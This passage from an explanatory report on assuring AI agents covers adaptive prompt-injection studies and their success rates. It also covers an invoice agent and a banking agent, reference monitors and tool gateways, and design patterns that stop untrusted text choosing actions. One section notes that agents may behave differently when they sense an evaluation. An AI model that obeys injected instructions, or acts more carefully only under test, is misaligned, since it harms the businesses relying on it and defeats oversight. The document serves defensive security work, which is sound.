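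By the formula for a run without failures, 0 violations in 72 prompts supports only an upper bound of about 4% on the violation rate, or roughly 400 violations in 10,000 requests. Microsoft makes a much stronger claim, that the rule deterministically reduces violations to zero. That claim is supported by the rule's position in the system and the data it reads.

Microsoft also ran 72 longer conversations to study the order of the agent's actions, and kept them separate from these percentages. An agent that reads a VIP's record before verifying the user has broken the requirement. Its final answer may look the same as a correct one, but the recorded tool calls show the order in which it acted.

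### What the zero depends on

Microsoft publishes the part of the rule that covers reading data. After a tool returns a record, the ACS software checks whether the tool is on a list of reading tools and whether the record's risk tier is sensitive. If both are true, it blocks the result and refers the user to a verified review portal. This part of the rule does not consider the conversation, so the user's wording cannot change the outcome, and there is good reason to expect the same result on the 73rd prompt and the 10,000th.

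The reasoning depends on two assumptions about the surrounding system. The first is that every service puts the risk tier in the field that the rule reads. The printed rule treats a missing tier as "standard" and lets the record through, so if the loan service stored the tier under another name, such as "client class", the rule would release every VIP's loan record. The second is that every tool that reads sensitive data is on the list, because this part of the rule applies only to listed tools. A developer who added a service and overlooked either requirement would recreate the original fault.

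More prompts would not reveal this weakness if all the services in the test supplied the field. A better test would remove the field from one record in each service. The bank could also reverse the default, so that the rule treats a missing tier as "restricted". A service that omitted the field would then stop working on its first day, and someone would fix it. With the printed default, the gap could go unnoticed for months.

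The timing of a check also matters. A check that runs after a tool call can withhold data from the model, but it is too late to stop a payment. Microsoft says the full rule covers actions as well as reads, and an approver should confirm that the check on an action runs before the action takes effect. Security engineers call a check that no request can avoid a "reference monitor", and the deposit check was not one for the bank as a whole.

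### Requests with no field to check

The same agent had a second fault that no such rule could fix. Some users pressured it by claiming authority that nobody had verified. A user might say that a manager had already approved a request. These requests were well formed, and no field in the data distinguished them from honest ones.

The original agent already had some protection. Its prompt stated that authentication, which proves who someone is, differs from authorisation, which gives that person permission to do something. The agent also had a trigger for certain keywords. Microsoft compared this version with a stricter prompt and with a classifier, a model that judges whether a request is coercive. It tested all three versions on the same 120 new cases.

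The stricter prompt and the classifier both reduced observed violations to 0%. The stricter prompt mishandled 47% of legitimate requests, while the classifier mishandled 27%, the same as the original agent. The classifier was clearly better, but a bank might still find 27% too high.

The classifier's score of zero provides less assurance than the rule's identical score. A classifier has to interpret the attacker's words, and inspecting its place in the system cannot show that it will interpret the next message correctly. The approver has only the test result, and even 120 clean trials would leave an upper bound of about 2.5% on the failure rate. The bound would be higher if only some of the 120 cases were coercive.

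Both tests used only synthetic cases, and Microsoft says the results illustrate a method and do not show how common such faults are. The company is also promoting its own tools. But the fault in the first test is easy to understand without the percentages, because three of the four services never called the check.

### Attacks that adapt to the defence

Microsoft set its test cases before comparing the three versions, which made the comparison fair, but a real attacker can change the cases. An adaptive attack is designed against a particular defence and revised after each failure.

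Several groups have measured how much this matters for prompt injection. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at the US standards agency NIST, describes how CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks on some of AgentDojo's office tasks, then tried them on other office tasks they had held back. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published defences, some against prompt injection and some against jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get around a model's safeguards. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, began with injections mostly from live websites and allowed up to 64 attempts on each task.

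| Study | Target | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adapted attacks |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| CAISI | An agent using a model from 2024 | 11% | 81% |
| Nasr and colleagues | Two defences that rely on prompting | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| Chen and colleagues | Seven agents on 1,024 web tasks | 0.5% to 4% | 31% to 95% |

Nasr and colleagues studied 12 defences, most of which had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero. Adaptive attacks beat most of them more than 90% of the time. The researchers chose a promising attack method for each defence and gave their attackers generous computing budgets, so the results show that a defence can fail against a well-resourced attacker but do not predict how often an ordinary criminal would succeed.

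Attackers can succeed more often by repeating the same attack. CAISI found that the average success rate across five attacker goals rose from 57% on one attempt to 80% over 25 attempts. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance, 25 attempts would almost always succeed, so some goals must have been much harder to achieve than others. CAISI suggests examining each goal separately, because an average can combine results for sending a harmless email with results for stealing a user's files.

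*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on the largest recent human test, a competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* confirms that every model failed at least once. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for the most resistant model to 8.5% for the least. Yet attackers beat the most resistant model at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%). An approver who saw only the 0.5% figure could badly underestimate the risk from a persistent attacker.

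The invoice agent is exposed to such attackers because another email costs almost nothing to send. If each hostile email had an independent 0.5% chance of success, an attacker would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 139 emails. The real success rate could be higher or lower. Participants in the competition could see the conversation and knew which action to aim for, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which reports on an earlier competition with 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, found that ten tries were enough to produce nearly all the targeted violations in most models.

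Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that models have improved since then. Attacks carried over from the Dziemian competition succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. The Google DeepMind researchers therefore built a stronger attacker, a group of 16 AI agents that share notes and can make up to 320 attempts in each of 100 scenarios.

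Gemini 4 Argon resisted in every scenario when weaker Gemini models ran the attack with 150 attempts per scenario. When the attacker was also Gemini 4 Argon, the same defending model resisted in 87% of scenarios, and in 66% when the attacker could use all 320 attempts. Testing with only the weaker attackers would have missed these failures.

These figures don't measure rates of harm in Google's products, because the attacker's goals were unrelated tool calls that were not necessarily harmful, and the researchers had switched off the defences outside the model. They also ran a smaller experiment with those defences on, using an older Gemini model and only 25 attempts per scenario. Their attacker succeeded in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios.

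An attack can also fail because it was a poor attack. *RAISED* (2026) presents a method for training models to resist injection and tests it with an adaptive attack. For most configurations, the attack software never received a signal it could use to improve. The paper concludes that "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness" and limits its claims to fixed attacks.

Some early evidence suggests that defences outside the model hold up better against adaptive attacks. *AutoDojo* (2026) applied adaptive attacks to five defences that had kept the success rate of fixed attacks near zero. The adaptive attacks regained some success against four of them, but not against Progent, which applies rules to an agent's tool calls. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) also tested Progent and found that an adaptive attack succeeded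 2.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% for a standard one. The paper acknowledges that this test used a single weak attack on one weak model. By contrast, *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found that adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against defences that had scored well on fixed ones.

An organisation should keep adding known attacks to its test suite, because attackers reuse them. But an adaptive attacker looks for cases the suite lacks. Testing with an adaptive attacker is a much better guide than a fixed suite, although a more capable attacker may appear next year. Kurakin et al. and Dziemian et al. both recommend adding system-level defences. For the invoice agent, that means asking what an injection could do after it had succeeded.

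### Test permissions and live permissions

The answer depends on the agent's permissions, which may differ between the test system and the live one. The company's isolated test copy needs its own logins and its own version of the finance system, so tests run there leave a gap in the evidence about the agent's permissions in the live system.

Suppose an administrator sets up the test login with read-only access to supplier records. In testing, every attempt by the agent to change a supplier's bank details fails. But the live agent uses an older account, from a previous payment program, that can edit those records. Running another thousand scenarios with the test login would not reveal the difference.

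Simulated tools have a similar limitation. In the tool-use scenarios of the Dziemian competition, a language model or a set of prepared responses supplied the results of tool calls. This was a reasonable way to study how models respond to attacks, but testers can't use a simulated payment service to find errors in the live service's permission checks, because the simulation doesn't include those checks.

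Permissions can also become outdated while an agent is running. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies describe a support agent that relies on authorisation decisions stored at start-up. An attacker compromises a third-party scheduling component, uses the agent to reach account functions that should have required a new check for each request, then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. A short test soon after start-up could miss this fault, because the stored decisions would still be correct.

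The company can reduce the gap by comparing the permissions of the test and live accounts line by line. It should then attempt the forbidden edit with the live credential on a dummy supplier record. This gives direct evidence about the system that will handle real money.

### Models that behave differently in a test

Even with identical permissions, the model may behave differently in a test than at work. The five countries' agencies warn that agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation. If the invoice agent is more careful with obviously artificial invoices, adding more of them to the test will measure that careful behaviour more precisely but won't show how the agent treats real ones. The agencies recommend varying the conditions and timing of evaluations. The company could also have clerks review a sample of the agent's live drafts and compare the error rate with the test result.

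How a task is framed can have a similar effect. Chen and colleagues asked 15 models to say whether web pages contained an injection, and separately gave the same models work to do on those pages. In about three-quarters of cases where a model followed an injection, it had flagged that injection when asked to look for one. A vendor's figure for how well a model detects attacks is therefore weak evidence that an agent using the model will resist them.

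A rule enforced outside the model avoids both problems, because the finance system blocks a forbidden edit whether or not the model treats the situation as a test.

### What tests can find in an architecture

There is a good case for testing even when the question is about architecture. Microsoft's evaluation found an architectural fault before anyone suspected the loan service. A person could have found the same fault by searching the code of each of the four services for a call to the authorisation check. That might have been quicker, but three services had gone into use without it.

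Generated tests can search systematically for missing checks. The bank has four services, two kinds of operation (reading and changing) and four risk-tier values, including "standard", which makes 32 combinations. If a fixed rule decides each one, a suite that tries all 32 comes close to settling the question for the current version of the system. It could still miss an indirect route, such as a monthly report that copies VIP records into an ordinary file. Someone who knows how the bank's systems fit together would have to add that route to the suite.

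For many harms, behavioural evidence is the best available, because no permission can prevent them. Against the most resistant of the seven agents that Chen and colleagues tested, adapted attacks succeeded 41% of the time when they aimed to change the agent's answer and 8% when they aimed to change something in an application. A permission could reduce only the second rate. A hostile invoice might cause the invoice agent to tell a clerk that a duplicate bill is genuine, and the clerk might then release the payment. The company can only measure how often the agent is fooled, train the clerks to check, and limit the size of payment that one clerk can release.

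Structural rules also have limits. Bensalem and colleagues argue that no single layer of checks is enough, because some facts become available only while the agent is working. In their example, a care robot receives an acceptable plan to visit three rooms, but one of them is closed for a clinical procedure. Similarly, a payment can match its order when the agent drafts it but become a duplicate an hour later, when a clerk pays the same bill by hand. A check when the payment is released would catch the duplicate.

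### Choosing what to cover

When a supplier or project team reports high coverage, the approver should ask which list the tests covered, because complete coverage of one list may be irrelevant to a question about another.

| What the tests cover | What a clean result supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Every type of invoice from last year | A low error rate on similar invoices | Whether the agent can change bank details |
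| Every attack in a published suite | Resistance to those attacks | Attacks that someone adapts to this agent |
| Every tool in ordinary use | The tools work as intended | What else each tool's credential allows |
| Every listed route to bank details, tried with the live credential | The system currently blocks those routes | Routes missing from the list, and later changes |

The five countries' agencies warn that evaluations may be sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly capture live conditions, which can make "reliable validation of agent security and system architectures nearly impossible". This warning is fair for the first two rows of the table, but it seems too strong for the last row when the list of routes is short and fixed rules control each one. Even then, the approver needs to examine how the system is built to have reason to believe that the list is complete.

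## What a structural guarantee is and how it is verified

To judge whether a list of routes is complete, an approver needs an exact statement of what the system should rule out. Engineers write this as an invariant, a condition that must hold at every step of every run, which lets them define a structural guarantee exactly. One invariant for the invoice agent is that no payment leaves the company's account without a recorded human approval.

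### The definition

Let S be the surrounding system, M the model and I the invariant. Let E be the environment, which includes the finance system, the staff and anyone who sends the agent an email, and let A be a list of assumptions about E. Then S guarantees I under A if:

∀M ∀E: E satisfies A ⇒ every run of S with M in E satisfies I

The symbol ∀ means "for every" and ⇒ means "implies". Under this definition, the invariant holds at every step, whichever model is connected to the surrounding system and however long it runs, in any environment that meets the assumptions. This includes future models, faulty models, and models that obey every instruction an attacker sends. The definition therefore covers prompt injection without requiring anyone to predict the injected text.

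An evaluation suite estimates something else:

P(a run of S with M₀ on a task drawn from D satisfies I)

Here M₀ is one particular model and D is the mix of tasks in the test. The result is a rate between 0 and 1, whereas a guarantee is either true or false. The rate can be 100% even when the guarantee is false, as when 1,000 clean runs missed the upload route to the bank details. A single run that breaks the invariant disproves the guarantee. If the guarantee is true, the company can change the model without verifying that invariant again, as long as the surrounding system and the assumptions stay the same. It would still have to measure how well the new model matches invoices.

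### The reference monitor

Security engineers worked out how to build such guarantees when the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported the conclusions of an expert panel, which assumed that a hostile user could write and run any program, much as the definition above allows for any model. The panel recommended a reference monitor. Every time a user's program tries to use data, a device or another program, the monitor checks the attempt against a list of what that user may do.

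Anderson made three demands of the mechanism that does this checking:

- The system must always invoke it.
- Nobody must be able to tamper with it.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

The panel checked a commercial computer of the time, the HIS 635 with its operating system GCOS III, against these demands. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But programs needed the operating system for input and output, and the hardware suspended its check while most of the operating system was running, so the check was not always invoked. If the operating system itself was counted as the monitor, then the monitor had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely, and testers had already broken into it several times.

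Anderson argued in the report that if a team of testers attacks a system and finds no flaw, the system's security is unknown.

The requirement that the monitor always run became a general design principle called complete mediation, which requires a system to check that every access to every object is authorised. The checks must continue during start-up, recovery and maintenance, when engineers are tempted to switch them off. The principle also requires a reliable way to identify who is making each request, and it makes saved decisions suspect, such as those the support agent kept from start-up. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend that a central service decide on each request as it arrives, and that agents prove their identity again before every privileged call.

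### A tool gateway as a reference monitor

In an agent, a reference monitor can take the form of a tool gateway, a program that receives every tool call and passes on only those its rules allow. The gateway is an enforcement point, meaning a place outside the model where software applies a rule to an action before the action takes effect. Whether it deserves to be called a reference monitor depends on details like these:

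| Demand | The gateway meets it if | The gateway fails it if |
|---|---|---|
| Always invoked | Only the gateway holds the password to the finance system | The agent's code has a copy of the password, or another tool can reach the finance system directly |
| Tamper-proof | The agent has no way to change the rules or the approval records | The agent can edit files, and the rules are in one of those files |
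| Small enough to verify | It applies a short list of fixed rules | It asks a language model whether each call looks safe |

The last failure is easy to overlook because a second model can seem like extra protection. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) explains the problem in terms of the trusted computing base, the set of parts on which a system's security depends. When a language model is one of those parts, as with the bank's classifier, the guarantee becomes statistical, and the paper suggests that provable defences may be impossible. A model can still be useful as an additional filter, provided that the invariant does not depend on it.

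Christodorescu and colleagues also warn that checks on tool calls can leave gaps. If an agent works by moving a mouse, a gateway receives only clicks at screen positions, and a rule about clicks cannot distinguish posting a comment from deleting a project. They describe ceLLMate, a system for browser agents that checks the web requests the clicks produce, because those requests show what the agent is doing. Each call to the invoice agent's payment tool includes a supplier, an amount and an order number, which a gateway can check. If the company replaced that tool with general screen control, it would have to move the check into the finance system.

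### Rules that a run-time check can enforce

A gateway watches one run as it unfolds and can stop it. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), worked out which rules such a mechanism could ever enforce. Any such rule must have all of these features:

- Each run passes or fails by itself, without comparison with other runs.
- Once a run has broken the rule, nothing that happens later can repair it.
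- Every violation shows up after a finite number of steps.

Computer scientists call rules of this kind safety properties. They state that some bad event never happens. Schneider's example is a rule against sending messages after reading a file, which a monitor can enforce with only two states. The monitor starts in a state that allows sending and switches permanently to one that blocks it when the program first reads a file. The invoice agent's gateway could use the same design to block emails to one supplier after the agent has opened another supplier's prices.

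Many reasonable requirements are not of this kind:

| Requirement for the invoice agent | Can a run-time check enforce it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No payment leaves without an earlier approval | Yes | The check can refuse the payment |
| Every supplier eventually gets a reply | No | However long the wait, the reply may still come |
| Every supplier gets a reply within three days | No, but it can detect a breach | The check cannot stop the clock or write the reply |
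| The agent matches 98% of invoices correctly | No | This is an average over many runs |
| Replies reveal nothing about other suppliers' prices | Not exactly | This depends on a comparison between runs |

Schneider notes that "nobody waits for ever" is not a safety property, whereas a maximum waiting time is. But not every safety property is enforceable. Basin and colleagues (2012) refine the theory by separating actions that a monitor can block from those it can only observe, such as the passing of time. The theory does not cover averages. *Science of Security Historical Perspective*, a presentation on this research, lists an average running time of three seconds as a rule that no such monitor can enforce. An accuracy target has the same form.

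Several monitors run in sequence enforce all their safety properties together, so the company can write one check for approvals and another for email recipients. Making a rule stricter never breaks a safety property, because removing possible runs cannot add a bad one, but it does make the agent less useful.

### Why secrecy is harder

Suppose the company wants a guarantee that its replies to one supplier, Adler, reveal nothing about the prices of another, Brandt. In one run, Brandt charges €19 a bracket, and the agent tells Adler that its price of €20.90 seems high. In a second run, everything is the same except that Brandt charges €23, and the agent tells Adler that its price seems fine. Neither reply mentions Brandt or its price, but anyone who knew how the agent behaved could work out from the reply whether Adler had a cheaper competitor.

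The leak is visible only when someone compares the two runs. Any two runs that differ only in Brandt's prices must produce the same replies to Adler. A gateway can inspect only the current run, so it cannot compare the agent's reply with the one the agent would have written if Brandt's price had been different.

Blocking can even cause a leak. Schneider points out that removing some of a system's possible runs may reveal a secret that the full set would hide. Suppose the gateway blocks any reply that contains another supplier's price. Adler could ask the agent to confirm a price of €19.50, then €19.40, then €19.30, and learn Brandt's price from the one email that got no answer.

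In practice, monitors protect secrets by enforcing a stricter rule that implies secrecy, such as the ban on emailing one supplier after reading another's prices. Such a rule also stops harmless emails. The company could avoid most of these unnecessary blocks by starting a new session for each supplier and limiting the order lookup to that supplier's records, so that the model never receives the prices it should not reveal. The guarantee would then depend on no memory carrying over between sessions. *Automata-based Confidentiality Monitoring*, by Le Guernic, Banerjee and colleagues, combines monitoring of a single run with analysis of the program's code, which shows what else the program could have done. This could help with the agent's ordinary code, but a language model's behaviour is not written out in code that can be analysed in the same way.

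### Verifying the invoice agent's payment route

An engineer who has a suitable invariant must show that the system satisfies it. The main methods for doing this need different inputs and produce different kinds of result.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Listing routes | System diagrams, accounts, credentials and code | Every known way to cause the effect, and the check on each |
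| Policy analysis | The written access rules and a question about them | A proof that no request breaks the rule, or a request that does |
| Model checking | A simplified description of the system's states and steps | A proof for that description, or a sequence of steps that breaks the invariant |
| System-Theoretic Process Analysis | The losses to avoid, and a diagram of who controls what | Unsafe actions, their possible causes, and new requirements |

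**Listing routes.** The engineer starts with the effect, money leaving the account, and works backwards. Suppose the company's bank accepts instructions from the finance system and from the bank's own website. The finance system has a release screen, where a clerk approves a draft and sends it. The screen blocks any draft without a recorded approval. At first, the screen appears to be the only way the agent's drafts can become payments.

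A search of the finance system's code for every call to the bank finds another one. Each night, a scheduled job pays rent, electricity and other regular bills by sending every draft marked "recurring". A manager approved those bills when staff set them up, so the job doesn't check for approval again. The agent's drafting tool can fill in every field on the draft form, including the recurring mark, so the agent could get a payment sent without a manager's approval.

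| Route to the bank | What starts it | Can the agent affect it? | Does it check for approval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release screen | A clerk | Yes, through its drafts | Yes |
| Overnight job | A timer | Yes, by marking a draft "recurring" | No |
| Bank's website | The treasurer, with a separate login | No | Yes, the bank requires a second person |

The agent has no permission to release payments, but the job would release them on its behalf. A hostile invoice that asked for a recurring payment could be enough to trigger such a payment. Removing the recurring field from the agent's tool would close this route, but a better repair is to move the approval check to the single piece of code that sends instructions to the bank. Any later route through that code would then be subject to the same check. The method depends on complete information, so it would miss a route through an old program that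 nobody remembered or a supplier's service whose code the company could not read.

**Policy analysis.** Many organisations write access rules in a language that software can evaluate. Analysis software can translate the rules and a question into logic, then search for a request that satisfies both. For example, the company might ask whether the rules would ever allow the invoice agent to release a payment. If the search proves that no such request exists, the result covers every amount, supplier and time of day.

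If the rules permit a request that the guarantee prohibits, the software produces an example. For instance, the guarantee might be that an agent can never release payments, while the rules let members of the accounts-payable group release payments under €500. If an administrator adds the agent to that group so that it can read the shared mailbox, the software would return a request by the agent to release €499.99. Amazon designed its open-source policy language Cedar to allow this kind of analysis. Cedar refuses any request that no rule permits, and a rule that forbids a request overrides any that permits it.

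The same technique can compare two versions of a policy and find any request that the new one allows and the old one refused. Christodorescu and colleagues want policy languages of this kind because an agent's proper permissions can change with its task. An agent asked to comment on one issue in a software project needs permission to write in one text box, and it no longer needs that permission when the user next asks for a summary. The invoice agent's job is stable enough for people to write its rules in advance.

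Policy analysis covers only the written rules, so it cannot show that every service checks them. The fault in Microsoft's banking agent was that not every service did. Policy analysis would also miss the overnight job, because the job runs under its own account, which the rules correctly allow to release payments.

**Model checking.** A model checker is a program that explores every state a system can reach. (The "model" here is a simplified description of the system, not an AI model.) Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, object that existing methods of this kind for systems with several agents need well-defined rules for how an agent moves from one state to the next, and that agents built on language models have none. The engineer can get round this by letting the checker choose any available tool call at every step. The result then covers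 all models, as the definition requires. (Replacing the model with a test program applies the same idea to the real system.)

Suppose the agent can edit a draft after creating it, because suppliers sometimes send corrected invoices. The description of one draft needs only four facts:

- whether the draft is in its original or changed version
- whether the recorded approval is for the original version, the changed version or neither
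- whether the recurring mark is on or off
- whether the money has left

These give 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 24 states. Two versions are enough because all that matters is whether the approved version and the current one are the same. The invariant also needs to be more precise, since an approval for €4,180 should not cover a payment of €41,800. Under the stricter invariant, money leaves only if the recorded approval is for the draft's current supplier, account and amount.

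| Design of the payment route | Reachable states that break the invariant |
|---|---:|
| As built | 6 |
| Approval check moved to the code that contacts the bank | 4 |
| Same check, which also requires the approved version to be the current one | 0 |

In the original design, the shortest violation takes two steps after the agent creates the draft. The agent marks it as recurring, and the job pays it. Moving the check removes that violation but leaves another, in which a clerk approves the draft, the agent changes it, and the release screen sends the changed version. With the final repair, the system can reach 16 of the 24 states, and none of them breaks the invariant. Regular bills still go through, because the manager's approval on record matches the payee and amount.

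The proof applies only to the description, and the real code may differ from it. For example, the description treats checking the approval and sending the money as one step. If the code does them separately, the agent could edit the draft between them. The number of states also grows quickly. Thirty more on/off facts would raise it from 24 to about 26 billion. Engineers often limit the search to runs up to a certain length, so the result doesn't cover longer ones.

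The five countries' agencies recommend System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) because security risks in agents often come from interactions between parts, even when no single part is faulty. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed STPA for safety engineering, and a version called STPA-Sec extends it to security. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent, such as paying money the company does not owe. Next they draw the control structure, which shows who or what directs each process and what information comes back. They then ask how each control action could be unsafe, and finally look for the causes.

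The clerk's approval is one such action. STPA looks for four kinds of problem:

| Kind of problem | Example |
|---|---|
| The action is missing | The clerk never approves a valid invoice, and the supplier stops deliveries |
| Taking the action is unsafe | The clerk approves a duplicate |
| The timing or order is wrong | The clerk approves before the brackets arrive |
| The action lasts too long or stops too soon | An approval for a regular bill continues after the contract ends |

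When the analysts ask why a clerk might approve a duplicate, they may find that the approval screen shows only the agent's summary, so the clerk cannot notice a mistake in it, even though every part works as designed and the access rules and the invariant both hold. This finding leads to a new requirement that the screen show the original invoice beside the order and any earlier payments.

STPA is therefore useful before the other methods, when the company is deciding which invariants it needs. It does not give a proof or a failure rate, and its findings depend on how well the analysts know the work. A team that left the overnight job out of its diagram would miss the fault in that job.

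### What the guarantee leaves out

The payment guarantee now depends on several assumptions, and each could fail without any change in the model.

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| Only one piece of code can instruct the bank | A new payment service connects to the bank directly |
| Only a person can record an approval | The agent gains access to a browser in which a clerk is logged in |
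| Nothing can change a draft between the check and the payment | A software update splits them into separate steps |
| The software does what its design says | A programming error or deliberate back door bypasses the check |

The guarantee from Anderson's reference monitor also depended on assumptions: that the system had correctly identified its users, that guards and locks protected the machines, and that the hardware worked. The report warned that a programmer could build in a secret way round the checks, so it recommended gathering the security functions into a few program modules, written by cleared staff in a secure environment.

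The company most needs to pay the right amount to the right supplier, but that cannot be an invariant of this kind because an enforcement point can only compare records. The company could require that the amount match the order, that the account match the one on file, that the warehouse has recorded a delivery, and that nobody has already paid the same invoice number. These invariants are useful, but a wrong payment could satisfy all of them. If 180 brackets arrived and a warehouse worker recorded 200, the payment would pass every check and the company would pay €4,180 instead of €3,762. The approval invariant has the same limit, since it requires a person to approve each payment but cannot ensure that the person is right.

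The company still needs measured rates for such questions, and two papers from 2026 propose ways to include measured evidence in agent assurance.

### Three layers with probability bounds

Bensalem and colleagues use "guarantee" in a weaker sense than the definition above, to mean a lower limit on the probability that a condition holds. They propose three layers of checks, each using information that becomes available at a different time. The user layer checks a plan against the user's intentions and the organisation's policies before the agent observes anything. The operational layer then checks whether the agent has authority to act in the current situation. The functional layer monitors the action, for example by limiting the force of a robot's arm. Each layer's guarantee is the next layer's assumption.

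If the three layers work with probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92, the probability that all of them work is at least 0.95 + 0.90 + 0.92 − 2 = 0.77, even if their failures are related. Measuring how well each layer performs on the cases that the earlier ones let through gives a better estimate. With the paper's illustrative figures, that estimate is 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96, or about 0.857.

Strong layers cannot make up for a weak one in this calculation. If the operational layer's figure falls to 0.75, the lower limit falls to 0.62, and raising the other two layers to 0.99 brings the limit back up only to 0.73. Another of the paper's formulas is wrong because it adds back the cases in which two layers fail together but does not correct for those in which all three do. Its supposed lower limit of 0.830 is therefore above the exact value of 0.826 for the same inputs.

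The case for checking at more than one time is strong, but the claim that exactly three layers are necessary is less convincing for an office agent, because the third layer mainly concerns physical movement. The probabilities are illustrations, and even 0.857 would mean a failure in about one run out of seven. The researchers describe their bounds as a target for certification that cannot yet serve as a certificate, partly because the steps of an agent's run are not independent.

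Bensalem and colleagues prefer yes-or-no guarantees where achievable, but consider them ill-defined for a whole system because a language model's output varies. Their objection is reasonable for a broad aim such as "the agent does what the user wants". But varying output doesn't prevent a yes-or-no guarantee for the payment invariant, which has to hold for every possible output.

### Simulation based on an industry's rules

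Tuan and Sanyal propose generating tests from an ontology, a structured description of an industry's concepts, roles and regulations. They first define an agent's "operational envelope", which resembles an authority record and includes permitted actions, subject areas, safety properties, regulations and a level of autonomy. Software then writes at least two scenarios for each regulation, one where the agent should apply it and one where the agent should detect a violation. If a rule has a threshold, such as reporting transactions above $10,000, the software adds cases just above and below it. An agent with a pass rate of 95% or more is approved, one from 80% up to 95% needs review by a person, and one below 80% is rejected.

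The study compared four ways of generating scenarios for finance, insurance and healthcare agents in the United States and Vietnam. It produced 1,800 scenarios and compared them with 125 regulatory requirements.

| Information given to the scenario generator | Requirements covered |
|---|---:|
| The agent's role and industry | 41% |
| Invented user types and scenario categories | 33% |
| Extracts from the ontology as plain text | 45% |
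| The structured ontology | 48% |

The structured ontology was clearly better than invented users, and this held with two other models as generators. Its lead over the other two methods could be due to chance. The researchers also planted 25 faults in agents. The ontology's scenarios exposed 40% of the faults when run, the lowest figure of the four methods, and the study found no evidence that the ontology improved fault detection.

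The experiment supports the modest conclusion that a structured list of regulations helps produce tests that cover more of the regulations than a cast of invented users does. Coverage of 48% is still far below the 95% the proposal requires. No agent in the pilot reached the pass rate for approval, and the software that would block unapproved agents exists only as a design. Tuan founded the company that makes the platform, and the same person designed both the ontology and the checklist used to score it.

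The verdict also depends on an average, although the envelope's safety properties are supposed to hold in every run, and better coverage would not fix this. An agent that released a payment without approval in one of 100 scenarios, and passed the other 99, would score 99% and be approved. The pass rate is a sensible measure of how well an agent applies regulations that call for judgement, but a single violation of an invariant should block approval, whatever the overall score.

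## Designs that stop untrusted text from choosing actions

The repaired payment route stops an injected instruction from releasing money, but an injection could still direct the agent's other work. The model reads every supplier's email with all four tools available, so a hostile email could make it draft payments for orders that nobody has invoiced, or ask fifty suppliers for order numbers it already has. The gateway would allow these calls because each one looks like something the authority record permits.

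A stronger approach is to build the agent so that outside text cannot choose its actions. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, state the principle behind such designs, which is that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger a consequential action. The agent's output should also be harmless to whoever receives it, with no text that manipulates another agent and no link that leaks data. The researchers doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can reliably guarantee this, so each of their six design patterns restricts what the agent can do.

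### The six patterns

In the action-selector pattern, the model turns a request into one of a fixed list of actions and never receives the action's result. For example, a shop's chatbot might only be able to fetch a link to the customer's last order or point the customer to the password settings.

In a plan-then-execute design, the model commits to a list of tool calls before it reads any outside data. If a user asks it to send today's schedule to their boss, it plans to read the calendar and then email the boss. An instruction hidden in a calendar entry cannot add a third step, but it can change the email's contents.

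Map-reduce gives each document to a separate copy of the model. Each copy has no dangerous tools and must answer in a restricted form, such as yes or no. Ordinary code or another model then combines the answers. In the researchers' example, an agent looks through a user's files for this month's invoices and emails them to the accounts department. Text in a hostile file can cause the agent to count that file as an invoice, but it cannot affect how the agent treats the other files, as long as the model writing the email does not read the files' text.

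The dual LLM pattern, which Simon Willison proposed in 2023, uses two models. A privileged model plans and calls tools but never reads untrusted text, while a quarantined model reads the text but has no tools. The quarantined model's answer goes into a named variable. The privileged model can use the variable's name in a tool call, and ordinary software fills in the value when it makes the call. Code-then-execute extends this by having the privileged model write a complete program.

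Context minimisation mainly protects against hostile users. A customer might ask a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and add an instruction to offer a huge discount. The system turns the request into a database search, deletes the customer's message, and has the model write its reply from the search results.

| Pattern | What the acting model may see | What it may decide | What the design guarantees | What the agent loses |
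|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The request, but no results | Which listed action to take | Returned data cannot influence the model | Requests that the list does not cover |
| Plan-then-execute | The request, then tool results | The list of calls, in advance | Outside data cannot add a call | The ability to change course after a result |
| Map-reduce | Restricted answers about each document | What to do with the answers | One document cannot affect the handling of another | Tasks that cannot be split by document |
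| Dual LLM | The request and the names of variables | Which tools to call, with which variables | The model with tools never reads untrusted text | Most decisions that depend on the text |
| Code-then-execute | The request and tool descriptions | A program, including its branches | Outside data cannot add a step | Tasks whose steps nobody can foresee |
| Context minimisation | The results, but no longer the user's message | The wording of the reply | The deleted message cannot directly steer the reply | Replies that respond to the user's own words |

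Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend combining patterns, because no single one is likely to deal with every threat.

### The invoice agent under CaMeL

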